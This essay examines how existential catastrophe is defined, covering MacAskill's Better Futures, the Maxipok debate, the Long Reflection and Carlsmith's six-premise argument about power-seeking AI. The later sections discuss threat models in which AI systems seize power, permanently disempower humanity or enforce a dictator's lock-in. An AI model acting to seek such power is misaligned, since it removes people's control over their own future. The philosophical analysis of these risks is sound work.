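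Stagnation could be dangerous. If existing weapons carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction every year and nothing ever changed, a civilisation would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting ten thousand. On these assumptions, the reason to worry about stagnation is that it leads to extinction, which is a reason that someone who dislikes space travel could accept.

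This argument doesn't apply to Cremer and Kemp's case, since they stipulate a billion years of sustainable life. Bostrom's own reasoning suggests that such a future is unlikely, because the longer a plateau lasts, the more chances there are for something to end it, upwards or downwards. The case is therefore more useful as a test of the definition than as a forecast. It shows that Bostrom's classes include a future that many people would be content to leave to their descendants.

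### Great futures as a narrow target

On a comfortable plateau, humanity gives up further development. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025) that humanity could keep developing, avoid every obvious disaster, and still miss most of what it might have had.

He starts with two quantities. "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if it does, as a percentage of the best feasible future. He illustrates them with 80% and 10%, which he says are close to his own views. If the best feasible future is worth 100 points, eliminating the risk to survival would add 2 points of expected value (a 20% chance of a future worth 10). Raising the quality of the surviving futures to the maximum would add 72 points (an 80% chance of gaining 90), which is 36 times as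 much. Raising it from 10% to only 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

The low figure for Flourishing depends on the claim that great futures are hard to reach. In the second essay of the series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a great future to an uninhabited island that an expedition hopes to find. The island is easy to find if it is large and close, but otherwise finding it depends on good navigation. They reject the view that the island is large, which they call "easy eutopia". They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a near-best future as one with at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future as one with at least 50%.

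One argument treats the value of a future as a product of factors. Suppose a good future depends on five things: how people treat one another, how they treat animals, how they treat digital minds, how much freedom they have, and how well they use their resources. If a society scores 60% on each and the scores are multiplied, its future is worth about 8% as much as the best one. If the scores are averaged, it is worth 60% as much. So two people who agree on what matters and on how well the society does on each factor could still disagree about whether its future is mostly great or a near-total failure.

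Whether this society counts as a catastrophe also depends on what one compares it with. MacAskill offers a second pair of figures, 95% for Surviving and 5% for Flourishing, which give the future an expected value of 4.75 out of 100. If humanity survives and gets a permanent future worth 5, the expected value given survival, it has done slightly better than the average of its prospects. Greaves's inequality measures losses from the expected future, so by that definition there is no loss. Bostrom's account of flawed realisation measures a future against what humanity could have achieved, which makes the same outcome an existential catastrophe because 95% of the value is permanently lost.

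MacAskill thinks even a society free of today's glaring flaws might be only slightly better than our world, compared with how much better the best feasible futures would be. People who find that strange may be judging futures against the present, as most of us do when we ask whether our grandchildren will be all right. The word "catastrophe" doesn't imply that the baseline should instead be the 99.99th percentile of possible futures.

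MacAskill says that his argument doesn't depend on objective facts about value. Someone who doubts that such facts exist can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. That helps only if reflection leads to a single set of values. If Grace is right that a person could end up with different values depending on arbitrary features of the process, there may be several different best futures, and a future that is 90% as good as the best by one set of values could be 5% as good as the best by another.

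### A world government at the price of 5%

If surviving futures differ widely in value, reducing existential risk may not be the best way to improve the future. Bostrom's Maxipok rule of thumb says that people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against this rule.

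They split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with catastrophe counting as zero. If the subscript *x* refers to the action and *b* to a baseline of doing nothing useful, the gain from the action is

(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) × K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> × (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

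The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the surviving futures better or worse.

The strong world government described earlier, which removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% less valuable, separates the two.

| Choice | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
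|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| World government | 100% | 95 | 95 |

Forming the government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 100, or +1, and a trajectory impact of 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. Forming it therefore loses 4 points, yet under Maxipok we should form it. It would be worth forming only if it removed more than 5 percentage points of risk.

Working this out requires a much finer standard of value than Maxipok does. Suppose two people agree about every fact but disagree about how much cultural diversity is worth. One thinks the government would make the future 5% worse, and the other thinks 0.5%. The second person compares 99.5 with 99 and votes for it. Someone who valued order above diversity might even think it improved the future. Followers of Maxipok don't have to settle this disagreement, provided they agree that life under the government isn't an existential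 catastrophe. So if human values are too incoherent to support fine measurements, the objection is a bigger problem for MacAskill and Assadi's method than for Bostrom's rule.

### Near-best or near-worthless

Maxipok would be safe to follow if trajectory impact hardly ever mattered. MacAskill and Assadi think its defenders assume that possible futures fall into two clusters, one of very high value and one of almost none, and that no action can move the outcome into the space between them. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and reject all three defences of it that they consider.

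Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would improve over time until they were nearly perfect. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controlled the whole world might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it in case it changed his mind.

A defender could instead argue that people run out of selfish things to buy, so in a very rich future even a weak wish to do good might direct most of the spending. But some selfish wishes have no limit, as when many people each want to be the richest person alive. People may also be mistaken about what is good, and someone might spend a galaxy's resources on temples to a favourite god.

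The next defence is that value has a ceiling, so most decent futures come close to it. The ceiling must be low enough for this to be true but high enough that our own world isn't already near it, so only a narrow range of ceilings would work. If value has no matching floor, bad futures also spread over an enormous range instead of clustering near zero.

The last defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than every other use that only futures devoted to it are worth much. Most possible arrangements of matter are certainly worthless, but MacAskill and Assadi point out that people don't choose among them at random. General Motors makes working cars even though most possible arrangements of matter aren't working cars.

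They present evidence on experience that points both ways. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences may be far better than ordinary ones. Research on perception points the other way, because the sensation of light or weight grows much more slowly than the stimulus.

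They also offer a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. They expect the guarantee to look better, or at least not clearly worse, which suggests that the best possible experience isn't a thousand times better than the best we know. They remain agnostic, partly because we may be bad at imagining the best possible experience.

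Two further considerations count against all three defences. First, different groups may divide up the resources of space, and the value of the whole would then depend on the fraction that went to groups that used their share well, which could be any size. Second, someone who is unsure whether futures fall into two clusters has to average over both possibilities, which usually puts some probability on futures between the clusters.

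A defender of Maxipok could also abandon Dichotomy and say that only extinction matters in the long run, because tyrannies and wars fade. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in, in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent, is at least as likely this century as extinction. A dictator might hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and in those years acquire an AI system that can enforce his constitution forever. Such a system could copy itself exactly and check its goals against stored backups. Once groups had settled different star systems, distance might make each territory impossible to conquer.

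### Replies to the case against Maxipok

In an online reply (listed in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*), Cotton-Barratt objected that a rule of thumb can't be false. Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb "at best", so Cotton-Barratt argued that critics should ask how often it gives good advice and whether another rule would give better advice. He said MacAskill and Assadi refute a much stronger principle, on which any action that does nearly as much good as possible overall must also do nearly as much as possible by reducing existential risk. In his view, this forces them to attack an equally strong version of Dichotomy, which he already finds implausible.

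He prefers a weaker version. Most lock-ins that would move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok already means avoiding them. He allows exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

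This is a reasonable defence of Maxipok, but it has a serious drawback for anyone worried about incoherent values. It saves the rule by counting many more futures as existential catastrophes, including some whose inhabitants might like their governments and economic systems, and it assumes a standard for judging whether each future loses nine tenths of the value.

Readers of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, raised two more points. First, if vast numbers of groups divide up the universe, their good and bad choices may average out, so that most surviving futures have about the same total value. Preventing extinction before the division would then matter most after all. Second, China, Russia and the United States might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent.

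### Where the line falls

None of these writers applies the debate about Dichotomy to the incoherence objection. Applying it is an inference from their arguments, but it explains much about which non-extinction claims are vulnerable to the objection.

Suppose two judges score every possible future from 0 to 100. One calls a future a catastrophe if it scores below 10, and the other if it scores below 50. If every future scores either below 5 or above 85, the judges will agree about all of them, even if their scores differ by a few points, so rough standards are good enough. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the judges will disagree about two in every five futures even when they give identical scores, and any difference in their values will add to the disagreement.

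Bostrom anticipated part of this. In a remark that MacAskill and Assadi quote, he said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. He meant useful for making decisions, but a sharp divide also makes the concept more resistant to disagreement about value.

For two clusters to answer the incoherence objection, the judges must also put the same futures in each. Suppose one judge cares only about pleasure and the other only about understanding, and each thinks the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any other. The first wants the galaxy filled with machines that feel bliss and know nothing, and the second with machines that know everything and feel nothing. Both divide futures sharply into wonderful and worthless, but each thinks the other's ideal is worthless.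 So of the three defences of Dichotomy, the claim that the best uses are far better than the rest helps least against the objection. The judges would mostly agree if decent civilisations all improved until they were nearly perfect by everyone's standards, or if value had a low ceiling that most people recognised.

If MacAskill and Assadi are right that futures form a continuum, there is no natural threshold for existential catastrophe. Some futures will still fall on the same side wherever anyone sets it, so a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of permanent, AI-enforced misery can leave the threshold unstated. But one who gives a 40% chance of an AI-run future that "loses most of humanity's potential" has to state the threshold and whose evaluation of futures to use, because otherwise two people could accept the number and expect quite different worlds.

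## Keeping options open as a substitute for an agreed standard of value

People who can't say which futures are good could leave that judgement to their descendants, who may be better placed to make it. On this view, humanity's potential is worth protecting because they may work out what to do with it, and an existential catastrophe would take away their chance to do so. Bostrom argued for something like this in 2013, and Ord built his plan for humanity around it in *The Precipice*.

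### Not knowing what is good

Bostrom's argument goes roughly like this.

1. We may be badly confused about what is valuable, and unable even to imagine the best futures.
2. If so, there is great value in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise value and steer by it.
3. The best way to do this is to make sure that there will be a later humanity with great powers and a tendency to use them wisely.
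4. Any existential catastrophe would prevent that.
5. So we have reason to prevent existential catastrophes before we know what is good.

The first step has some historical support. *Quotes about the long reflection* (Aird, 2020) records MacAskill's point that people have always accepted things as common sense that now look horrifying, and that we are very probably doing the same. MacAskill thought it could be worth spending hundreds or thousands of years on moral reflection before settling other stars, so that we don't take our errors with us.

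The second step relies on option value, the value of being able to decide later, after learning more. Suppose humanity must either settle the galaxy or stay on Earth for good. One choice is worth 100 and the other 0, and we have no idea which is which. Choosing now is worth 50 on average. If a period of reflection would lead us to the right answer 90% of the time, and humanity had a 90% chance of getting through that period with both choices still open, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100, or 81. If the chances were 60% and 80%, waiting would be worth 48, slightly less than choosing now.

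Bostrom wants humanity to reach a state with far better judgement and global coordination, and far more technology and resources, without corrupting its values on the way. Coordination and technology give people more options, judgement helps them foresee what each option would bring, and sound values make them want to choose well.

Ord's version has three phases, which *What is existential security* describes with long quotations from his book. Humanity first reaches existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. In the second phase, the Long Reflection, people take their time to work out which future would be best. They start trying to achieve that future only in the third phase.

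The order matters because reflection could take a long time. Ord guesses centuries or more, and the EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists other proposals, including one of "thousands or millions of years". Even a small constant risk adds up over such periods, so Ord wants the risk to keep falling. If it started at 1% per century and fell by a tenth of its value each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90%, however long the future lasted.

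*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post, reproduces Ord's account of the purpose of this reflection. He hopes for a final answer to which future is best. This may be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, or otherwise the one people would converge on through ideal reflection. If convergence is impossible, he would look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views. In a note, he discusses people with different views making deals and dividing up the galaxies.

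Neither author defines existential catastrophe purely in terms of reflection, but their arguments suggest such a definition. An event would be an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroyed humanity's ability to work out what is good and to change course. Extinction without successors would count, and so would the permanent tyranny. So would the valley where an AI keeps a few million contented humans, because they can think about the good life but can't do anything about the world outside. A comfortable humanity that stays on Earth would not count as long as it could change its mind.

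Asha and Ben gave different probabilities of existential catastrophe because they disagreed about how bad a comfortable life under AI control would be. Under this definition, both could say 45%, since both expect humans to lose control in that future.

### Options nobody would want

Every decision closes some options. A treaty that permanently stopped anyone from grinding Saturn's moons into gravel would close an option that few people would miss. If potential were simply the number of futures still open, making permanent tyranny impossible would reduce humanity's potential.

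Bostrom recognizes that having an option can be dangerous. In a footnote, he says that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, in case long deliberation shows a quick end to be preferable, which he considers fairly unlikely. He adds that acquiring them might be beneficial only if humanity were already wise enough not to use them by mistake.

The best reply is to let reflection also decide how much each option matters. An option then matters to the extent that well-informed people, thinking freely, might want to take it. The gravel counts for little, because nobody expects them to want it. The ability to reflect and steer matters most, because every other option is useless without it.

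This works well for events that end humanity's control altogether, but less well for events that only narrow its choices. Take the event that rules out space travel and changes nothing else, and suppose there is a 30% chance that a reflective humanity would side with Asha about the value of the galaxy and a 70% chance that it would side with Ben. To measure how much of humanity's potential was lost, we would need to know how much the galaxy matters on Asha's values compared with Ben's. Putting off the decision doesn't solve this problem of exchange rates between standards.

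### If reflection never settles

In Bostrom's argument, value is something we may not have discovered yet. According to the incoherence objection, there may be nothing to discover, because a person could end up with different values depending on which arguments she encountered first. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of that person would value, and finds it difficult to say which idealised version that is.

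He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and asks whether an altruist's ideal reflection should include reading it. Before reading it she would call it brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. More information doesn't obviously help, because she could know every fact and still have to decide which of her conflicting desires to favour. We could ask which way of reflecting she prefers, but she may be torn about that too. We could also ask which way she would prefer after reflecting ideally, but that is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best one.

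Requiring that the person approve of the process afterward does not help much either, because someone who brainwashed her could make her approve of the brainwashing.

This undermines the calculation in favour of waiting, which assumed that reflection would find the right answer 90% of the time. That figure is meaningless without a standard for what makes an answer right. If the standard is the values she ends up with, reflection and brainwashing both always succeed.

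Reflection by a whole species also raises the question of who takes part. *Reading List Preview* points out that people who took part in the Long Reflection might conclude that anyone who still disagreed with them hadn't reflected enough. Ord compares the period to the Renaissance, but most people alive then took no part in it. *The Long (Self-)Correction* questions whether lack of time is humanity's main problem. If people are unsafe as builders and overseers of powerful AI, giving them longer to think may not be enough.

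Ord's conciliation is a partial answer. Asha could have the distant galaxies and Ben the Earth, and each would get most of what they wanted. But someone who finds suffering intolerable wherever it occurs will not be satisfied with her own galaxy if her neighbours fill theirs with suffering. The parties also need some way to agree on their shares, and the strongest might insist on the largest.

Another answer, from Carlsmith, is that the possible endpoints of reflection may differ but still have a lot in common. He thinks it unlikely that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating as many bricks as possible. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting procedure can still all reject one under which everyone loses horribly. Someone could therefore treat the endpoints as admissible standards and look for futures that are terrible by all of them, without waiting for reflection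 to settle on one.

He also suggests giving up the idea that any idealised self has the final say. A person can consult such selves as advisers, but has to decide for herself which ones to trust, and some of those decisions create her values instead of discovering them. This seems the best reply to the objection, but it changes the argument for keeping options open. If there is no answer to discover, a permanent tyranny takes away people's chance to choose for themselves, not their chance to find the answer. That is a loss only to someone who values people having that choice. The autonomy-centred standard in the earlier table measured much the same thing.

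### The price of waiting

Some critics doubt that humanity could make itself safe first and reflect afterwards. The EA Forum entry cites Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* and Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) for the criticism that removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global government and the enhancement of human minds. The Long Reflection was supposed to be about those decisions.

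Bostrom concedes part of this. He worries that humanity may discover a technology that lets almost anybody cause enormous destruction, and he admits that a world government strong enough to monitor everyone could itself lead to permanent stagnation or lasting repression. He also does not think that humanity can stay where it is. He compares it to a rocket in mid-air, which could save fuel by hovering but would crash when the fuel ran out. The rocket would do better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

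A defender can reply that some safeguards close fewer options than others. MacAskill includes explicitly temporary commitments among his ways of keeping options open. If a ban on settling other stars lapsed after fifty years unless governments renewed it, it would leave later generations more options than a permanent ban. It would also protect them less, since a reckless government could let it lapse. Temporary safeguards can make the trade-off between safety and options less harsh than the critics suggest, but they don't remove it.

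Delay also has drawbacks. Bostrom calls a wait of several million years "brief", because humanity would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use. That makes sense to Asha, who cares about the total, but it won't console a seventy-year-old woman if the reflection postpones a technology that could cure her illness. Judging how bad a delay is requires a standard of value, and people were waiting because they hadn't agreed on one.

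Others don't share the goal of the reflection. In the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter attributes Hanson's opposition to a fundamental difference in values, since Hanson doesn't particularly want to steer the distant future by what people care about now. Someone who is certain of a revealed religion, or of total utilitarianism, may also see little point in centuries of open discussion. The more confident people are in their values, the less they expect to learn from reflection and the more they stand to lose if everyone else ends up disagreeing with them.

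Even so, people who are certain of their values may doubt that they will prevail. Suppose five factions each want to make their own values permanent, and each has a one in five chance of succeeding. All five might prefer an arrangement that rules out no faction's views, much as political parties accept elections they could lose. They would then have a reason to keep options open even if they saw no value in reflection. A faction that expects to win lacks this reason, and it is also the faction most able to close off everyone else's options.

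### The standard that remains

Keeping options open postpones the hardest comparisons of value, since nobody has to decide this century how a galaxy full of happy people compares with a contented Earth. In the meantime it still relies on a standard of value, though a less detailed one. By that standard, it is far better for informed people who can correct their mistakes to decide the future than for a tyrant or chance to determine it.

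Asha, Ben and many others could accept that much, although applying it still takes judgement. Bostrom's condition that humanity's values must not become corrupt requires a way to tell corruption from improvement. If an AI gradually persuaded everybody that they wanted to live in the valley, people would disagree about whether humanity had changed its mind or been corrupted. They could also disagree about whether machines that outlived us and reflected better than we do would be continuing humanity's reflection.

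The definition based on reflection also has a problem once the reflection ends. Ord wants people to think for a long time before they commit to one vision of the future. An irreversible commitment removes the ability to change course, so the definition, taken literally, would make it an existential catastrophe for humanity to act irreversibly on its final answer, even if that answer was right.

One way to avoid this is to exempt final choices that are good, which brings back the full standard of value. Another is to exempt any final choice that people make freely after enough reflection. Bostrom couldn't accept the second exemption. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers to grant humanity any wish for its future, and he says that even if everyone agreed on the wish, they would run an existential risk, because the future they chose might turn out to be dismally flawed. Someone who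 thinks, as Carlsmith does, that choosing partly creates values could accept this exemption if the choosers were free and well informed. Bostrom therefore still needs the full standard eventually, but on Carlsmith's view the thinner standard of free and informed choice can replace it.

Neither exemption would cover a virus that killed everyone or a regime that seized permanent power by force, so the two sides can agree that these are catastrophes without agreeing on whether moral questions have answers.

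## How AI risk arguments get from lost control to existential catastrophe

The incoherence objection may not affect the forecast that AI will permanently take control from humans, even if it undermines the judgement that this would be a catastrophe. How much the objection weakens a warning about AI therefore depends on where in the argument the writer makes that judgement.

### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith separates the forecast that humans will lose control from the judgement that this would be an existential catastrophe more clearly than most writers on AI do. His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could do by gaining power over people.

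He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the probabilities. The figures date from April 2021 and cover the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
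| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 1 to 5 are about what will happen, though "disempowers" is a little vague. A standard of value enters at premise 6.

That premise covers several very different futures. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might win power through widespread destruction, even by killing everyone, but that they might also do it largely by peaceful means, such as supplying goods and services that people want. Humanity is disempowered in either case, so his 95% applies both to futures that nearly everyone would dread and to futures that people would disagree about.

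### Why Carlsmith thinks disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith, loosely following Ord, counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it makes the futures that humanity could realistically have far less valuable. He invites readers to substitute their own definition, as long as it picks out events that anyone who cares about the long-term future should be extremely concerned to prevent.

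The word "realistically" is there to avoid a problem Greaves found with measuring potential by the best future still possible. By that measure, an AI takeover might not reduce our potential, because the AI could always choose to create a splendid future. Carlsmith compares this to jumping out of a window, which he could do but won't. But he notes that if we weigh futures by their probability instead, learning bad news can count as a catastrophe, as with the leaked proof that the dictatorship was permanent. His example is learning that the universe is much smaller than we had thought. Greaves's imaging method handles this case too, but Carlsmith leaves the problem open.

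He offers surprisingly little support for the premise itself. He says he hasn't thought about it very much, yet he is more confident in it than in any other premise. Much of his discussion replies to people who expect a good future under AI rule.

Some people think that all sufficiently intelligent minds will end up wanting similar things, perhaps because those things are objectively right. Carlsmith considers this a bad reason for optimism. If engineers build an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing. It won't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even once it has learned what humans mean by "good". Others hope that intelligent agents will discover that cooperation benefits them. He finds this harder to assess, but points out that the incentive to cooperate depends on the balance of power, and that it would be unwise to count on cooperation from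 machines much more powerful than we are.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments that AI could be catastrophic, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini discuss a related view from the philosophers Müller and Cannon. On this view, a machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and would seek ethical coherence, so it might not keep whatever arbitrary goal it started with. Bales and colleagues reply that many generally intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals in this way.

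If machines did converge on good goals, they would be less likely to seize power and would do less harm if they seized it, which would weaken two parts of Carlsmith's argument. But this hope is difficult to combine with the incoherence objection. If different people arrive at different values through reflection, it is not obvious which values the machines would converge on.

Carlsmith also mentions that the AI systems in charge might be conscious, feel pleasure, get what they want, or share some of our values. He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. Anyone who thinks flourishing machines could make up for humanity's loss would have to estimate those likelihoods before accepting his 95% figure.

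He thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, but that humans should choose it deliberately and with full knowledge. He wants humans to avoid losing control before they are mature enough to understand that choice, though he doesn't claim they have a deep right to rule over the machines they build. His position is close to Bostrom's and Ord's case for keeping options open.

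This concern doesn't fit Carlsmith's definition perfectly. Imagine two worlds in the year 2500 in which humans and AIs govern together and everyone lives well. The only difference is that in one the humans agreed to the arrangement long ago, and in the other the AIs imposed it. Someone who measures value by welfare would rate them equally. The imposed arrangement would count as a catastrophe only if being imposed upon is itself a very large loss. Carlsmith could also argue that imposed futures usually turn out worse. That seems a better basis for his premise, because people with quite different values could accept it, but he would then need evidence about what such AIs are likely to do with their power.

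### What happens when the last premise changes

Suppose someone accepts all of Carlsmith's figures except the last, and thinks disempowerment has only a 50% chance of being an existential catastrophe. The estimated risk of existential catastrophe falls from 5.1% to 2.7%, even though she still thinks there is a 5.4% chance that humans permanently lose control by 2070.

Her 50% could mean that there is a right answer and she doesn't know it, in which case more thought might move her towards 0% or 100%. Or she might think that her values leave several standards open, and that such a future would be an existential catastrophe by half of them. More thought wouldn't help then, and she could more accurately say that the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind is between 0% and 5.4%, depending on the standard.

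She can narrow that range by dividing the disempowerment cases by outcome. Suppose that of the 5.4 percentage points, 2.4 come from cases in which everybody dies and nothing of value replaces them, 1 from cases in which survivors live in lasting misery, and 2 from cases in which they live comfortably. If, by all of her standards, extinction is worse than the expected future and lasting misery is a catastrophe, the range is now 3.4% to 5.4%, because only the comfortable cases are still in dispute.

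The other premises affect the total more than the last one does. Carlsmith reports that low and high estimates for all of them gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. One reviewer called 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to over 10%. If his last premise was still at 95%, lowering it to 50% would reduce a total of 10% to about 5.3%.

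In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith reports the probabilities that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave his premises when the company Good Judgment surveyed them. Their median for the premise that power-seeking would lead to full disempowerment was 5%, against his 40%. For the last premise, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, it was 40%, against his 95%. Multiplying their medians for all six premises gives about 0.2%, although they put the overall risk at 1% when asked directly. Substituting his figure for the last premise raises the product to only 0.5%, while substituting his figure for disempowerment instead raises it to 1.7%.

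Carlsmith doesn't defer to forecasters on the last premise because he thinks it is largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. That is reasonable, since being good at forecasting elections and wars doesn't show that someone can judge which futures are worth having. But then his own 95% for that premise isn't a forecast either, and readers can reject it without being worse at predicting AI.

### Arguments that bring in values earlier

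Some versions of the argument make the value judgement harder for readers to replace. Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter one with three premises, the last of which is that misaligned systems will disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". He gives this premise 20%. Someone who disagrees with that figure might have a different view of AI, of what makes a future good, or both, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

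Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, keeps all six of Carlsmith's premises, labels the last one Catastrophe, and states each as a separate claim that doesn't assume the earlier ones. All the grounds he mentions for denying Catastrophe, such as person-affecting ethics and the hope of better successors, are reasons why a future without humanity might not be bad. But Carlsmith's premise also covers futures in which many humans survive. A critic could reject all of these grounds, agree that extinction would be a disaster, and still doubt that it would be a disaster for humans to live contentedly on a reserve.

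Thorstad himself criticizes the forecast, arguing that AI systems may find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it. The risk argument therefore depends on dangerous misalignment, since nobody would worry about a system whose only misalignment was putting slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea.

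He suggests two ways to define dangerous misalignment. In "rapid swamping", an AI values some goal so much that a feasible amount of success outweighs the disvalue it places on disempowering humanity. Engineers could in principle discover this by studying the machine. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI gives human disempowerment much less disvalue than would be desirable. Engineers would have to know how bad disempowerment is to apply this second definition, so it already includes the judgement that Carlsmith saves for his last premise.

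The same thing happens whenever writers define misaligned goals as those that are undesirable from a human perspective, a definition Thorstad quotes from Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. Carlsmith avoids this by defining misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers didn't intend and that results from a problem with the system's objectives.

The version of the argument that Grace criticises brings in values halfway through, with the claim that the outcomes advanced AI systems want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe. If the incoherence objection defeats that claim, the rest of the argument shows only that machines with some goals may take control. If the objection defeats Carlsmith's last premise, his forecast that humans will permanently lose control is unaffected, as are his reasons for each step.

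### Warnings that name the outcomes

The simplest way to avoid the difficulty is to warn only about death. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which many leading AI researchers signed, was about the risk of extinction, as was the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes scenarios in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all humans, and sorts them by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself.

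Even the phrase "almost all" doesn't require a standard of value, because Critch and Tsimerman are classifying killings rather than measuring the value of lost futures. They hope that explaining how such killings could happen will build public support for preventing them.

But warnings of this kind leave out any takeover that people survive. Some philosophers therefore define AI catastrophe with a list. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on the paper *AI Survival Stories* by Herman Cappelen and colleagues, reports their version. On their account, AI destroys humanity if it is responsible for one of these outcomes:

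- human extinction;
- near-extinction, in which the population is drastically reduced over thousands of years;
- loss of autonomy, in which humans can no longer "make meaningful choices and control their own destiny".

Cappelen and colleagues also mention a future in which AIs take over the world government but otherwise leave humans to flourish. It isn't obvious whether this counts as loss of autonomy. People could still choose their work, their friends and their religion, which are meaningful choices, but they couldn't choose their government. If losing control of their collective destiny counts as losing autonomy, then AI has "destroyed humanity" in a world where everyone is healthy, busy and reasonably happy. The word "destroyed" would mislead most readers, even if they agreed that something had gone badly wrong.

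Bales and colleagues count both globally devastating harm and threats to human "existence, autonomy or potential" as catastrophic. Any one of these is enough, so extinction counts even if nobody can say what "potential" means. That word matters only in cases the other items miss, such as a humanity that is free and comfortable but never leaves Earth. The objection that human values are incoherent can therefore make borderline cases unclear, but it can't undermine the whole list. It is a bigger problem for a single probability covering the whole list, because readers can't tell how much of the figure comes from the disputed cases.

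*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives each of the three endpoints its own probability and has a fourth branch for disasters from which humanity recovers. Readers can then leave out any outcome they don't consider catastrophic, but they can't simply add up the rest, because the outcomes overlap. If extinction has a 5% chance and permanent loss of meaningful human influence has a 20% chance, and extinction counts as such a loss, the chance of at least one is 20%, not 25%.

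The paper treats extinction as existential on the assumption that no successors would carry on humanity's prospects. It acknowledges that classing disempowerment as existential involves normative judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. For example, if a small committee kept full control over the AI systems, humans would still have influence, but the other eight billion people might feel just as disempowered as if the machines had taken over.

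### Bad futures under human control

The committee suggests a further worry, that AI could give power to the wrong people. Carlsmith deliberately excludes such cases from his 5%. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024), Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart describe how even well-meaning people could ruin the future for almost everyone else.

1. People who agree about what is good in today's world might, if they had much more power, want futures that the others would consider catastrophic.
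2. AI may give some people or groups that power.
3. The result may be catastrophic by the values of most other humans.

They imagine a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With almost unlimited power, the utilitarian might replace humans with systems that produce pleasure efficiently and know nothing of the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss. AI Impacts quotes a 2024 essay in which Carlsmith suggests that different people's values agree about familiar cases because they fit the same ones, but diverge when somebody turns them into systems and pursues them to extremes.

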